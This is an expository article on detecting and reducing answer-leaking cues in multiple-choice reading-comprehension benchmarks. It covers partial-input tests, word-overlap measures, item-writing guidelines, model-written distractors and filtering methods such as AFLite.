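Researchers trained ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, with and without passages on three datasets. On RACE++, an enlarged version of RACE, it scored 85.0% with passages and 57.3% without. On CosmosQA, which asks common-sense questions about a text, it scored 84.5% with and 68.5% without. On ReClor, a set of graduate-level logic questions, it scored 69.8% with and 51.8% without.

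The model trained on RACE++ without passages also scored 54.0% on CosmosQA, again without passages and with no training on CosmosQA. Liusie and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was using general knowledge and not just the habits of one dataset's writers. This is reasonable, but writers of different datasets may share some habits. Transfer was much weaker in other directions. The model trained on CosmosQA scored 38.7% on RACE++ and 27.8% on ReClor, where its score was barely above chance.

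Three graduate students then answered questions without the passages. They got 92% right on the 100 questions with the lowest entropy and 32% on the 100 with the highest. So people and models agree at the extremes, though Berzak and colleagues found no sign of agreement across the whole range. The graduate students may also have known more than the online workers in the earlier study.

The passage measure was less reliable at low values. On the 50 questions where the passage gave the model the least information, the passage raised the model's accuracy by 3 points but the students' by about 25. Some of the items it flagged did require people to read the passage. A low value is a good reason to review an item, but I wouldn't delete it on that basis alone.

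### Language models that see only the options

Large language models can pick correct answers from the options alone, without any training on the benchmark. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the options from three question-answering datasets. The models beat the majority baseline, which always chooses the most common answer, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

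*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* (2025) extends this to reading comprehension. With both the passage and the question removed, language models consistently beat the majority baseline on five benchmarks. Two explicit strategies, eliminating distractors one at a time and imagining a passage that would make an option correct, gave about the same accuracy as simply asking for an answer. The study concludes that the models were probably reasoning and not just exploiting flaws in the data.

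Equal scores are fairly weak evidence for this. When the correct option is the most carefully worded, a model that relies on that cue could choose it directly or first write a paragraph eliminating the other options. Its accuracy would be the same either way.

#### Reading the models' reasoning

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined the models' written reasoning. They ran 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). These questions test knowledge and have no passages, so the models received either the question and options or only the options. The researchers prompted them to use any strategy necessary. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

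All 12 models beat chance when given only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved full-input accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but improved options-only accuracy in just 15. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason more helped only slightly. If models guessed from the options mainly by clever deduction, more reasoning should probably have helped more.

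The researchers then sorted, by strategy, 180 samples of the reasoning models gave on ARC when shown only the options. The strategies included recalling facts about the options, eliminating false ones, identifying what several had in common and guessing the missing question. Some of the reasoning relied on shallow cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

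When a model guessed the question and chose the correct option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. This suggests that the models often succeeded by working out the question and answering it.

But the model might instead choose the correct option, "The river flooded the street", because of some shallow cue and then write a question to fit it. That question is much more likely to match the real one than a question written to fit "Rent had become too expensive". A stricter check would replace the correct option with another distractor and test whether the model can still infer the question.

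The written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its answer, although it passed some basic checks. For example, another model could predict the chosen answer from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the reasoning mentioned cues that the researchers had planted. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had memorized some questions from training.

#### BenchMarker's combined check

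The BenchMarker toolkit, from Balepur and colleagues, uses this idea to test individual items. Three language models get only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. BenchMarker then compares the guessed question with the real one and reports a shortcut only if the models chose the correct option but their question doesn't match.

The second condition makes a large difference. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but BenchMarker counted only 6% as having shortcuts. The comparison of questions is imperfect. GPT-5, the best judge, agreed with a person on 82% of a validation sample, while a judge that never reported a shortcut would have agreed on 64%.

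Memorization is a bigger problem, because a model that had memorized an item might recall both the question and the answer from the options, and the combined check would then count its success as harmless. The same toolkit, BenchMarker, searches for online copies separately and found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. An author should read the two results together.

The check also needs changing before anyone uses it on a reading benchmark. All 12 datasets in BenchMarker's audit test knowledge or reasoning without a passage, so inferring the question and answering it is close to the intended task. But a model that infers the question "Why did Mara move her shop?" and correctly guesses that the reason was a flood still hasn't read the passage. For reading items, a match between the inferred question and the real one explains how the model succeeded, but that success shouldn't count as reading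 comprehension.

### Finding out why a guess succeeded

A score above chance without the passage shows that something other than reading the passage can produce correct answers, but it doesn't identify the cause. The options may share words with the question, the answer may be general knowledge, or the model may have inferred what the missing text said. The model may also have memorized the item or picked up a pattern in how the writers construct questions and options. These causes need different repairs, so it's worth finding out which one is responsible.

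The simplest method is to change one thing and test again. To look for question–option overlap, the author can reword options to keep their meaning but share no words with the question. For example, "Her shop was under water" could become "The building had flooded". A model using general knowledge should be about as likely to choose the new version, while one matching words should do worse.

Any rewording might disturb a model, so the author also needs a control in which the options change just as much but keep the shared words. The same items appear before and after, so the comparison should be paired. If *b* items go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, then

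$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

With 70 items lost and 40 gained, *z* is 2.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Running the unchanged items twice shows how many answers differ between identical runs.

To test for general knowledge, the author can remove the detail in the question that makes such knowledge useful. For example, "What could people buy at Mara's bakery?" becomes "What could people buy at Mara's shop?" The options are still bread, shoes, petrol and newspapers, but there is much less reason to choose bread. If accuracy falls to chance across many such items, general knowledge was probably the main reason it was higher before.

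Balepur, Desai and Rudinger give an example of testing whether a model picks the odd one out. A question asked which of four things would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle. One item proves little about a benchmark, but a benchmark author could make the same kind of change to a few hundred items.

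Memorization is harder to isolate because a model may still recall an item after it has been reworded. New items written by the same writers under the same instructions are a better test. If a model guesses the answers to the published items much more accurately than the answers to the new ones, the published items were probably in its training data.

An author can also keep the options and change the question, so that a different option becomes correct. In the harder version of Mara's item, "Why did Mara move her shop?" could become "What did Mara's brother do?", and the answer would change from the flood to the ovens. A model given only the options can't get both questions right unless it gives different answers to the same options. *Possible Stories* (2022) is a dataset built this way, with several questions for each set of options. A model trained without the questions, or with only the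 options, scored lower on it than on RACE and two other reading datasets. The score without the passage was still relatively high, because reusing the options doesn't stop a model from guessing the answer from the question and options.

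## Writing questions and distractors that do not give the answer away

Most overlap cues come from the way people write items. A writer reads the passage, picks out a fact and turns it into a question and a correct option, often in the passage's own words. The distractors have to be wrong, and the easiest way to guarantee that is to invent them, as the writer of Mara's original item did.

### Shortcuts that question writers take

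Malaviya and colleagues studied how 73 crowd workers wrote 1,225 Wikipedia questions. They paid the workers about $15 an hour, asked for challenging questions that nobody could answer from the question or the passage alone, and logged each worker's time and keystrokes.

They then scored every worker on six signs of mental shortcuts. Two measured low effort, using the time a worker spent and the amount they typed. The others were listing the correct option first, taking it from the first or last sentence of the passage, reusing the same wording across questions, and copying from the passage. The researchers averaged each score over all of a worker's items because a habit can leave a pattern that a model learns, while a single copied phrase means little.

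To find out whether the shortcuts made items easier, they ran several solvers that had only part of the information or used it crudely:

| Test-taker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overlap model | 42.3% |
| RoBERTa, no passage | 42.4% |
| RoBERTa, no question | 59.5% |
| RoBERTa, only the passage's first and last sentences | 56.0% |
| One of the researchers, after 30 seconds with the passage | 79.8% |

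These solvers did better on items by workers who took more shortcuts. Copying was one of the better predictors of their success, while time and effort predicted little, so a slow, diligent writer can still produce items with a strong cue. Part of the link between copying and the overlap model's success is expected, since both depend on shared words. But the copying measure doesn't distinguish correct options from distractors, and copying equally into all four options would not have helped the overlap model find the answer.

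The overlap model behind the 42.3% is a logistic regression that uses shared words, the length of each option, and word embeddings, which let it match related words. It scored 17 points above chance on these questions even though the researchers had trained it on questions by other writers. The habits it had learned were evidently common enough to appear in a new group of writers who had been told to write hard questions.

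Workers who took one shortcut also tended to take others. About 14% of workers were in the top quarter on at least four of the six measures, compared with the 4% or so expected if the measures were unrelated. Some of this is unsurprising, because a worker who types little also tends to finish quickly. Still, it makes sense to count overlap separately for each worker. The researchers found no easy way to predict who would take shortcuts or when. Passage length, the number of names in the passage and the number of items a worker had already written made little difference.

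### Three sets of writing rules

The creators of MCTest, Belebele and OneStopQA all tried to stop writers from producing items like Mara's, but their rules cover different cases:

| Benchmark | When the correct option copies the passage | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| MCTest (MC500) | At least two distractors must also appear in the story | No requirement |
| Belebele | At least some distractors should be copied too | No requirement |
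| OneStopQA | Writers should avoid this where possible | Each distractor has a set relation to the passage |

#### MCTest

Richardson and colleagues enforced their rule with a program that checked each item before a worker could submit it. They exempted items whose correct option isn't in the story so that writers could still ask questions such as "How many candies did Susan eat?", where the reader has to work out the total. A worker who thought the program was wrong could bypass the check by adding a special term to the option.

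The program ignored function words and word endings, and counted an option as appearing in the story if at least half of its remaining words, rounded down, did. This test is lenient. If the distractors in Mara's item were "The street was too narrow", "The shop was too small" and "Rent had become too expensive", the first two would count as appearing because "street" and "shop" are in the passage, and the item would pass. But the correct option would have an overlap score of 5/5, while no distractor would score above 2/5.

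Requiring distractors to use words from the story can also make them less plausible. One of MCTest's sample questions asks for the name of the troublemaking turtle and offers Fries, Pudding, James and Jane. All four words occur in the story, so checking which one appears there doesn't reveal the answer. But someone who hasn't seen the story would rule out the two foods and have an even chance of guessing James.

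Smith and colleagues credit the rule with making MC500 more resistant to word matching than MC160, which was written without it. The sliding window with distance scored 67% across all of MC160 and 58% across all of MC500. Some of this drop may have other causes, since Richardson and colleagues tuned the solver on part of MC160 and changed several other instructions between the two collections. Even if the rule caused the whole drop, the 58% score shows that word overlap remained a strong cue to the answer.

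#### Belebele

Bandarkar and colleagues gave their writers eight guidelines, each with a good and a bad example, and sent feedback over five rounds of writing. Two of the guidelines cover copying from the passage. If the correct option is copied word for word, at least some of the wrong options should be too. Writers should also aim for a balance between questions with copied answers and questions with answers in their own words.

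Another guideline is to avoid copying whole phrases from the passage into the question, so that it is harder for a solver to find the relevant sentence by matching it with the question. The remaining guidelines are to write plausible options and specific questions that require the passage and no other information, and to avoid double negatives, vague qualifiers such as "very", and questions about extremes such as "the greatest", which can be matters of opinion.

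#### OneStopQA

Berzak and colleagues gave each option a role. Option A is correct and normally rewords the critical span. B is a plausible misunderstanding of that same span. C uses another part of the passage, either by borrowing its keywords or by stating something true that doesn't answer the question. D sounds plausible but has no support in the passage. (The letters are labels for the writers, and don't determine the order in which test-takers see the options.)

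One of their items is about Bolivia's objection to an international drugs treaty. The question asks for the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs:

| Option | Unigrams in the elementary passage | Bigrams |
|---|---|---|
| A. Regulating international policy on drugs (correct) | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| B. Discussing whether indigenous people in Bolivia should be allowed to chew coca leaves | 8/13 | 4/12 |
| C. Discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution | 4/7 | 1/6 |
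| D. Negotiating extradition agreements for drug traffickers | 1/6 | 0/5 |

A solver that chooses the option with the largest share of matching words gets this item right, but one that uses the number of matching words or the share of matching bigrams chooses B. This is a good result for a single item, because different kinds of matching lead to different options.

A weakness of these roles is that D will often have the least overlap, as it does here, because it has no support in the passage. A test-taker who always eliminated the option with the least overlap and guessed among the rest could then score up to 33%. Writers can reduce this risk by using some of the passage's words in D's unsupported claim.

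Berzak and colleagues also have rules for how the options compare with one another. They prefer all four to have similar wording or all four to differ. If three are alike and one stands out, that one should be correct no more often than any other. They discourage making B the opposite of A, and they want options of similar length.

#### Advice from exam writers

Teachers and exam boards have dealt with some of the same cues for decades. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) drew 31 guidelines from 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. *Haladyna (2002)*, an online list of the guidelines, warns against "clang associations", which are options that repeat or resemble words in the question, and against pairs or triplets of options that point to the correct one. It recommends basing distractors on mistakes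 that students typically make.

The checklist in *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, a study of a Spanish exam, also flags questions whose correct option has the most elements in common with the other options.

None of these lists mentions overlap with a passage, probably because most classroom and medical questions don't come with a passage. But *Multiple Choice Item Writing Rules*, from Penn State University's Schreyer Institute, suggests writing distractors that are true but don't answer the question. This is useful for reading tests, where such a distractor can be a sentence copied from the passage, like "Her brother kept the original ovens".

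### Repairing Mara's item

Suppose the writer keeps the correct option and replaces the three distractors with false statements built from the passage's words. The last column compares each option with the passage's second sentence, which answers the question.

| Option | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | Second sentence only, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river flooded the street (correct) | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 5/5 |
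| Her brother kept the shop | 5/5 | 4/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| The old mill had the original ovens | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0/4 | 4/7 |
| Her brother opened the old mill | 6/6 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 3/6 |

The correct option now ties with two distractors on single-word overlap. The sliding window with distance gives the correct option the lowest score of the four, 2.29, and selects "The old mill had the original ovens", which scores 4.51.

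The repair is incomplete, though, because the correct option is still the only one that copies an unbroken phrase from the passage, so matching trigrams or 4-grams identifies it. It also has the highest score against the second sentence, so a solver that finds that sentence first will get the item right.

Two distractors in the style of OneStopQA would help. "The river flooded the old mill" misstates the second sentence using only words from that sentence, so it ties with the correct option in the last column. "Her brother kept the original ovens" is copied word for word from the passage, so it scores 100% at every length. But the first distractor also shares "the river flooded" with the correct option. If a benchmark's writers always paired the correct option with a near copy like this, a test-taker who saw only the options could narrow the choice to two.

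If the writer keeps the three repaired distractors from the table but rewords the correct option as "High water had reached the premises", the item gains a reverse cue. The correct option's only match with the passage is "the", so it scores 1/6, while the distractors score 5/5, 6/7 and 6/6.

Rewording the correct option prevents simple matching, and borrowing the passage's words makes distractors tempting. Both are good advice, but a writer who does both in every item can easily create a new shortcut, because the correct option then tends to be the one that shares the fewest words with the passage.

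### Balancing the whole set

Individual items can't be neutral on every measure of overlap, but they don't need to be, as long as, across the benchmark, copying from the passage doesn't help predict which option is correct.

Suppose that every option is either copied or fully reworded. If *k* of an item's four options are copied, the correct option should be one of them in *k*/4 of such items. For example, when two options are copied, the correct option should be copied half the time. A test-taker who always picks a copied option, or always picks a reworded one, will then be right 25% of the time.

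Questions that follow the MCTest and Belebele rules can still give the answer away. An MC500 writer who does the minimum copies words from the passage into the correct option and two distractors, so a test-taker who guesses among those three will be right 33% of the time. A single copied distractor could satisfy Belebele's guideline, which raises this to 50%. When the correct option is reworded, neither rule prevents the writer from copying all three distractors, and a test-taker can then always find the answer by choosing the only option that isn't copied.

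Varying only the correct option doesn't solve the problem either. If writers copy every distractor but reword the correct option in half of the items, choosing the option with the least overlap will give the right answer in all of the reworded items and a quarter of the others, or 62.5% overall.

A simple precaution is to choose at random which options will copy the passage's wording before choosing which one will be correct. For one item, the writer might draw "copy, reword, reword, copy" and then separately draw the position of the correct option at random. Few options are entirely copied or entirely reworded, so the writer still has to count the overlap afterwards. Some questions also won't allow the assigned pattern, and if writers make exceptions mostly for correct options, word overlap will again hint at the answer.

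Negated questions need particular care because they tend to have a reverse cue, where the correct option shares the fewest words with the passage, as in the question about what James did not eat. One of Belebele's sample questions asks what the passage doesn't mention as affected by an insect's ability to fly. The options are "Reproduction", "Life span", "Food gathering" and "Efficiency", and the correct one is "Life span". The passage says that flying helped insects "find food and mates more efficiently", but the writer reworded most of this in the options, so only "Food gathering" shares an exact word with the passage. Choosing the option with the least overlap therefore leaves a three-way tie that includes the correct option. A program that also matches "efficiency" with "efficiently" can narrow the tie to "Reproduction" and "Life span".

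### Distractors that are also correct

The closer a distractor is to the passage, the more likely some readers can defend it. In Mara's item, "The old mill was safer for the shop" would be tempting because it takes most of its words from the relevant sentence. But if the river has just flooded the old street, it is also a reasonable answer. Even "The old mill had the original ovens" is a bit risky. The passage says that Mara's brother kept the ovens but not where, and if he kept them at the mill, that might have been a reason to move there.

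Berzak and colleagues measured how often items lack a single correct answer. For each question, three people read the passage and said whether one option, several or none was correct. All three found no single correct answer for 18.3% of RACE questions but only 3.4% of OneStopQA questions. The true rates could be higher, because a question counted only if all three judges rejected it, or lower, because the judges may have rejected some questions that were merely hard. Lai and colleagues had estimated 5.5% for RACE.

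Results from a second group, who answered questions in a laboratory, support the judges' view. Berzak and colleagues estimated from the judgments that a perfect reader would score about 88.8% on RACE and 97.9% on OneStopQA. The laboratory group scored 84.7% and 95.3%.

OneStopQA is good evidence that writers can weaken the word-matching cue without accepting more invalid items. The sliding window does even worse on it than on RACE's high-school exams, and few of its items are invalid. Within RACE, word matching works less well on the high-school exams than on the middle-school exams, but far more of the high-school questions were invalid (22.5% against 8.0%). Assigning roles to the distractors, as OneStopQA does, may help because the writer has to know why each one is wrong. But OneStopQA's items also went through several rounds of revision and a pilot test, so the low number of invalid items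 can't be attributed to the roles alone.

Software can help writers spot distractors that could be defended as correct. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, adapted a reading model to score each option separately, so that it could mark more than one as correct. On RACE++, it flagged 8.2% of the distractors as possibly correct. About 80% of the options it marked as correct were correct according to the answer key, and it found 73% of the correct options. Both figures assume that the key is right, so a flagged distractor counted as an error even if it was defensible. Writers can treat a flag as a reason to reread the item.

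### Options that are harder than the passage

Rewording an option can also turn a reading question into a vocabulary question. A learner of English might understand from the passage that the river flooded Mara's street but get the question wrong because they don't know the word "premises".

OneStopQA has a milder case in its item about Bolivia. The elementary passage says the treaty "controls" drugs policy, but the correct option uses the harder word "regulating". All three versions of a OneStopQA passage share the same questions and options, so simplifying the passage doesn't make its options easier.

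*EMBRACE* (Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye, 2023) rates the difficulty of RACE's high-school questions with a scheme from educational research. The scheme treats a word-for-word match between the passage and the correct option as easiest and a match through synonyms as harder. Answers that readers must infer from the text are harder still, as are those that also need outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Dutch" refers to the Netherlands. Rewording to remove overlap will therefore usually make the test harder, so a lower score afterwards may not be entirely due to the missing cue.

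MCTest's writers had to write both the stories and the options using only words from a list of about 8,000 that a seven-year-old is likely to know. This kept the options simple but left writers with fewer synonyms. Smith and colleagues think the limited vocabulary partly explains why word matching works so well on MCTest.

Writers can often keep the rewording simple by changing the whole sentence instead of replacing words one by one. "There was water everywhere" shares no words with Mara's passage, and a young child could understand it.

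### Distractors written by language models

Many benchmark authors now have language models write the distractors, and sometimes the whole item. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether the correct options in these items overlap more with the passage than the distractors do. Evidence on related cues suggests that this depends on which model writes the distractors and what input it gets.

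A common method is to give a model the question and its correct answer and ask for wrong answers. Zotos and colleagues did this with five models on exam questions without passages. On a reading item, the same prompt would probably recreate the original cue. A model given only "Why did Mara move her shop?" and "The river flooded the street" has no information about the brother, the mill or the ovens, so it can only copy from the correct option or make something up, such as high rent. An author should also give the model the passage and specify which distractors should use its words.

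Zotos and colleagues' results also show how much the choice of model can matter. They measured how prevalent each option was on Wikipedia, not its overlap with a passage. When three Qwen models wrote distractors for SciQ, the correct option was the most prevalent in 38% to 39% of questions, slightly more than with the original distractors. With distractors from Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, it was the most prevalent in only about 20%. All five models were given the same prompt, so a cue that one model introduces may be missing, or even reversed, when another writes the distractors.

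Mixing human and model writing within an item is especially risky. Balepur and colleagues, in their critique of multiple-choice evaluation, cite HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones. Of the benchmarks they know of, it is the one where models score highest when given only the options, presumably because the models can distinguish the two kinds of writing. They recommend using the same writer, source and generation settings for all the options. In a reading benchmark, one model could reword the correct option and write the distractors in a single step, which should make the style more uniform but doesn't guarantee equal word overlap.

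*KRISTEVA* (2025), a benchmark on interpreting literature, used OpenAI's o1-preview to write distractors that mirror the structure of the correct answer. This prevents the correct option from standing out. But if the distractors are all variations on the correct option, they can also give it away, according to the medical checklist.

Some generated items seem hard to guess. *SciCustom* (2026) describes a method for turning scientific material into multiple-choice questions. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the options and a simplified question, without the scientific context, it scored 22%, close to random guessing. This is encouraging evidence against cues in the options, but a test without the passage can't rule out word overlap between the options and the context.

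Generated distractors can also be defensible answers. In the 2026 audit that introduced the BenchMarker toolkit, Balepur and colleagues reported that repairing older benchmarks with model-written distractors lowered models' scores, as intended, but also added implausible distractors and questions with several correct answers. A lower score is therefore poor evidence that a repair worked, since a model also scores lower when the answer key marks a defensible answer wrong.

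Asking another model to rate the distractors may not catch this. *D-GEN* (2025), which trained a model to write distractors, tried GPT-4o as a judge but found it unreliable and used human ratings instead. The paper suggests that GPT-4o may have given high ratings to some distractors that were actually correct. A judge rating plausibility could easily make this mistake, because no option is more plausible than a correct answer.

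*From Model to Classroom* (2025) compared reading questions written by people with ones written by language models, for Portuguese elementary students. Overall quality was similar, and some questions from both sources had unclear answers, but the distractors written by people attracted more students. If hardly anyone chooses a distractor, a four-option question works more like a three-option question, and guessing becomes easier.

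The type of question also affects how easy an item is to guess. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) examined items about news articles that most people could guess without the text, mainly because the events were widely known. Questions about the text itself, such as "What does the text say about ...?", were harder to guess because every option could be plausible. GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote fewer of these than people did. Those models are now old, but explicitly asking a newer one for such questions takes little effort.

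## Filtering and revising items after they are written

Good item-writing rules reduce overlap cues but don't eliminate them, as MC500 showed. So some finished items usually still give away the answer, and the author has to decide which items to keep, rewrite or throw out.

### Rejecting items by their overlap scores

The simplest procedure relies mostly on counting. Bandarkar and colleagues had a language-services company write Belebele's questions in five rounds. After each round, the researchers read a sample of the questions and used a program to calculate overlap features for all of them, looking for questions that a test-taker could answer without the passage, without the question or from a single sentence. They used the results to decide whether the round was good enough and what feedback to give the writers. They also explained to the writers how models and people approach such questions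 differently, which they felt improved the questions substantially.

In the last round, about 20% of the questions failed the program's checks and were discarded. At that rate, a company has to write 1,125 questions to deliver 900. The counting takes almost no time, and the slow part was reading questions by hand.

Bandarkar and colleagues don't report what counted as failing. This matters, because a filter with the wrong rule can create a new cue.

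### Why dropping every match overshoots

An obvious rule is to drop every item in which the correct option has the highest word overlap with the passage. The table below describes an invented benchmark of 1,000 four-option items with no ties in overlap. Each row gives the number of items in which the correct option has a given overlap rank.

| Rank of the correct option | Before filtering | Drop every top-ranked item | Aim for a win rate of 25% | Equalize all ranks |
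|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overlap | 400 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| Second | 250 | 250 | 250 | 150 |
| Third | 200 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Lowest overlap | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Items left | 1,000 | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| Score from always choosing the best rank | 40% | 42% | 31% | 25% |

The win rate starts at 40%, which is a clear cue. Dropping all 400 top-ranked items lowers it to zero, which creates a reverse cue. A test-taker can rule out the highest-overlap option every time and score 33% by guessing among the rest. Always choosing the second-highest option scores 42%, so dropping the items has made the test slightly easier to game.

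In a benchmark with no cue, the correct option has the highest overlap in a quarter of the items, so the filter should remove only the excess. Let *N* be the number of items and *S* the number of wins, with ties split as before. Dropping *k* outright wins reduces both *S* and *N* by *k*. Setting (*S* − *k*)/(*N* − *k*) equal to 1/4 gives

$$k=\frac{4S-N}{3}$$

Here that is (1,600 − 1,000)/3, or 200 items. If *S* is less than *N*/4, the benchmark already has a reverse cue. The author should then drop *N* − 4*S* of the items in which the correct option isn't among the options with the highest overlap.

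The program should choose the *k* items at random from the outright wins. Dropping the ones with the widest margins would leave correct options that only ever win narrowly, and a test-taker could then learn that an option far ahead of the others is usually wrong. The program should also draw separately for each common question type, so that a cue in "who" questions can't cancel out an opposite cue in another type.

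Even when the win rate is exactly 25%, the second-ranked option in the invented benchmark is right 31% of the time. Equalizing all four ranks removes this cue too, but leaves only 600 items. This balances only one overlap measure, and an author who tried to equalize every measure at every n-gram length would soon run out of items. Balancing the strongest cue and checking that the others are small is more practical.

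### Asking people to guess before they read

Unlike counting overlapping words, a pilot with human readers can detect questions whose answers people already know and questions with two defensible answers. For OneStopQA, one person drafted all the questions on an article, a second reviewed them, and the two settled their disagreements. Berzak and colleagues then tested the questions on paid online participants.

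Each trial had three pages. Participants first saw a question with its options and guessed the answer. They then read the paragraph, and finally answered the same question with the paragraph hidden. Each article had 96 participants, which gave 32 people per question, half of them reading the elementary version and half the advanced one. The researchers revised any question that met one of these criteria:

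| Result of the pilot | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Over 60% choose the correct option before reading | People can guess the answer |
| Under 50% choose it after reading | The question or options are faulty |
| Over 95% choose it after reading | The question is too easy |
| Over 30% choose the same distractor after reading | The distractor is faulty |
| An option's popularity differs by over 30 points between versions | The question may suit only one level |

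The 60% threshold is lenient. With 32 people, an item is revised only if at least 20 guess correctly, which almost never happens by luck on a sound item. But an item that each person has a 50% chance of guessing would reach 20 only about 11% of the time. The pilot therefore finds glaring cases, such as the question about what people could buy at Mara's bakery, but misses many moderate ones.

The comparison between versions has the opposite weakness of raising false alarms. It compares two groups of 16 people, so if 80% of readers at both levels would choose the correct option, a gap of over 30 points would arise by chance about one time in 20. These false alarms do little harm because they only prompt someone to reread the question.

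Mara's original item would probably pass the guessing test, since high rent is as plausible a guess as a flood. The pilot might still flag it as too easy if at least 31 of the 32 people got it right after reading. The author would also need the overlap counts to identify the copied phrase as the reason.

A pilot like this takes nearly 2,900 participants, with 96 people for each of 30 articles. Berzak and colleagues hope that testing a model with parts of the passage removed could eventually find faulty items without human participants.

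### Timing people as they search

Pang and colleagues used the 45-second search described earlier to sort QuALITY's questions. Five people tried each question under that time limit. Three to five others read the whole article without a limit, answered the question, and judged whether it was clear and answerable.

A question was removed only if no option won a majority of the untimed readers' answers or if most of those readers found it ambiguous or unanswerable. This removed 883 of 7,620 questions. Questions that most of the five timed searchers missed were labeled as the hard subset, which has 3,360 questions, or 49.9% of the final benchmark. Writers earned a bonus of $1.20 for each clear question that the untimed readers got right and most searchers missed, which gave them a good reason to avoid answers that a keyword search could find.

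The whole process cost $9.10 per question. To make sure the searchers were trying, the researchers mixed in questions that a quick search could answer, such as who said a particular line. The searchers got 83.8% of these right.

The standard for labeling a question hard rose over time because the searchers improved with practice. Their accuracy on the writers' questions rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. If five searchers answered independently, each with the average accuracy for the round, a majority would miss a question 69% of the time in the first round but only 35% in the last. The same question could therefore be about twice as likely to be labeled hard in the first round as in the last.

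Readers with unlimited time still did well on the hard questions, scoring 89.1% compared with 97.0% on the easy ones. But the best model without access to the article scored 38.2% on the hard subset, not far below its 43.3% on the full test set. Timed search is a good way to find questions that people can answer by skimming, but not those that a model can answer from the question and options alone.

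### Filtering with models

To find items that a model can guess, authors usually test models with part of the input missing. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) did this with the 1,000 test questions in *ReClor*, which come from graduate admission exams. They trained five language models on the options alone, four times each with different random seeds. They counted a question as easy if at least one model got it right in all four runs. This produced 440 easy questions and 560 hard ones.

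The four runs were meant to rule out luck, since four independent random guesses are all correct only 0.39% of the time. But runs of the same model on the same training data aren't independent. They tend to select the same options, so a lucky choice in one run will often recur in the others. Some of the 440 easy questions are therefore probably sound.

The scores on the hard set also suggest that the filtering went slightly too far. Yu and colleagues tested larger versions of three of the models on the answer options alone and on the options with the question, always without the passage. Five of the six scores were below the 25% expected by chance, and the lowest, 20.4%, was about 2.5 standard errors below it. The options that these models favor are now slightly less likely to be right than the others, as in the invented benchmark.

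With the full input, RoBERTa-large scored 75.5% on the easy set and 40.0% on the hard set. Graduate students scored 57.1% on the easy set and 67.2% on the hard set. They answered only 100 questions in all, so the difference between their two scores is about one standard error, but the scores are no evidence that the hard questions are harder for people.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) uses a simpler rule, dropping any question that at least two of three recent models answer correctly without the passage. If all three models guessed independently at random, this rule would still discard 16% of sound questions. It marked 64.4% of the questions in RACE. Removing them would have left too few per passage for the paper's purposes, so RACE stayed unfiltered. The models may have memorized some of the marked questions, because RACE has been public since 2017.

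#### Adversarial filtering and AFLite

Adversarial filtering repeatedly uses a model's correct answers to make a dataset harder, until the model performs poorly. SWAG and its successor, HellaSwag, applied it to distractors. A program generated many wrong options, a model identified the ones that were easy to reject, and the program replaced them with others. This requires a large supply of generated distractors and mixes human and machine writing within an item.

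AFLite removes whole items instead. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the procedure, which in outline is:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to convert every remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining items at random, train a simple classifier on one part, and let it predict the answers in the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
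3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, but only if their scores reach a set threshold.
5. Go back to step 2 with the items that remain. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

Repeating the filtering helps because each removal changes which remaining items are predictable. On SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000 and RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of examples in a single pass with one model, accuracy fell only to 72.1%. With a random subset of the same size, accuracy was 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop.

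Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. The classifiers in AFLite usually use the complete item, so they can't distinguish an item that leaks its answer from one that is easy to understand. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples.

For a reading benchmark, it makes more sense to hide the passage from the classifier. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, took this approach with questions about images and videos. Using cross-validation, they trained a model on the text of some questions and scored how well it could answer each of the others without the image or video. Their filter removes the highest-scoring questions and then rescores the rest.

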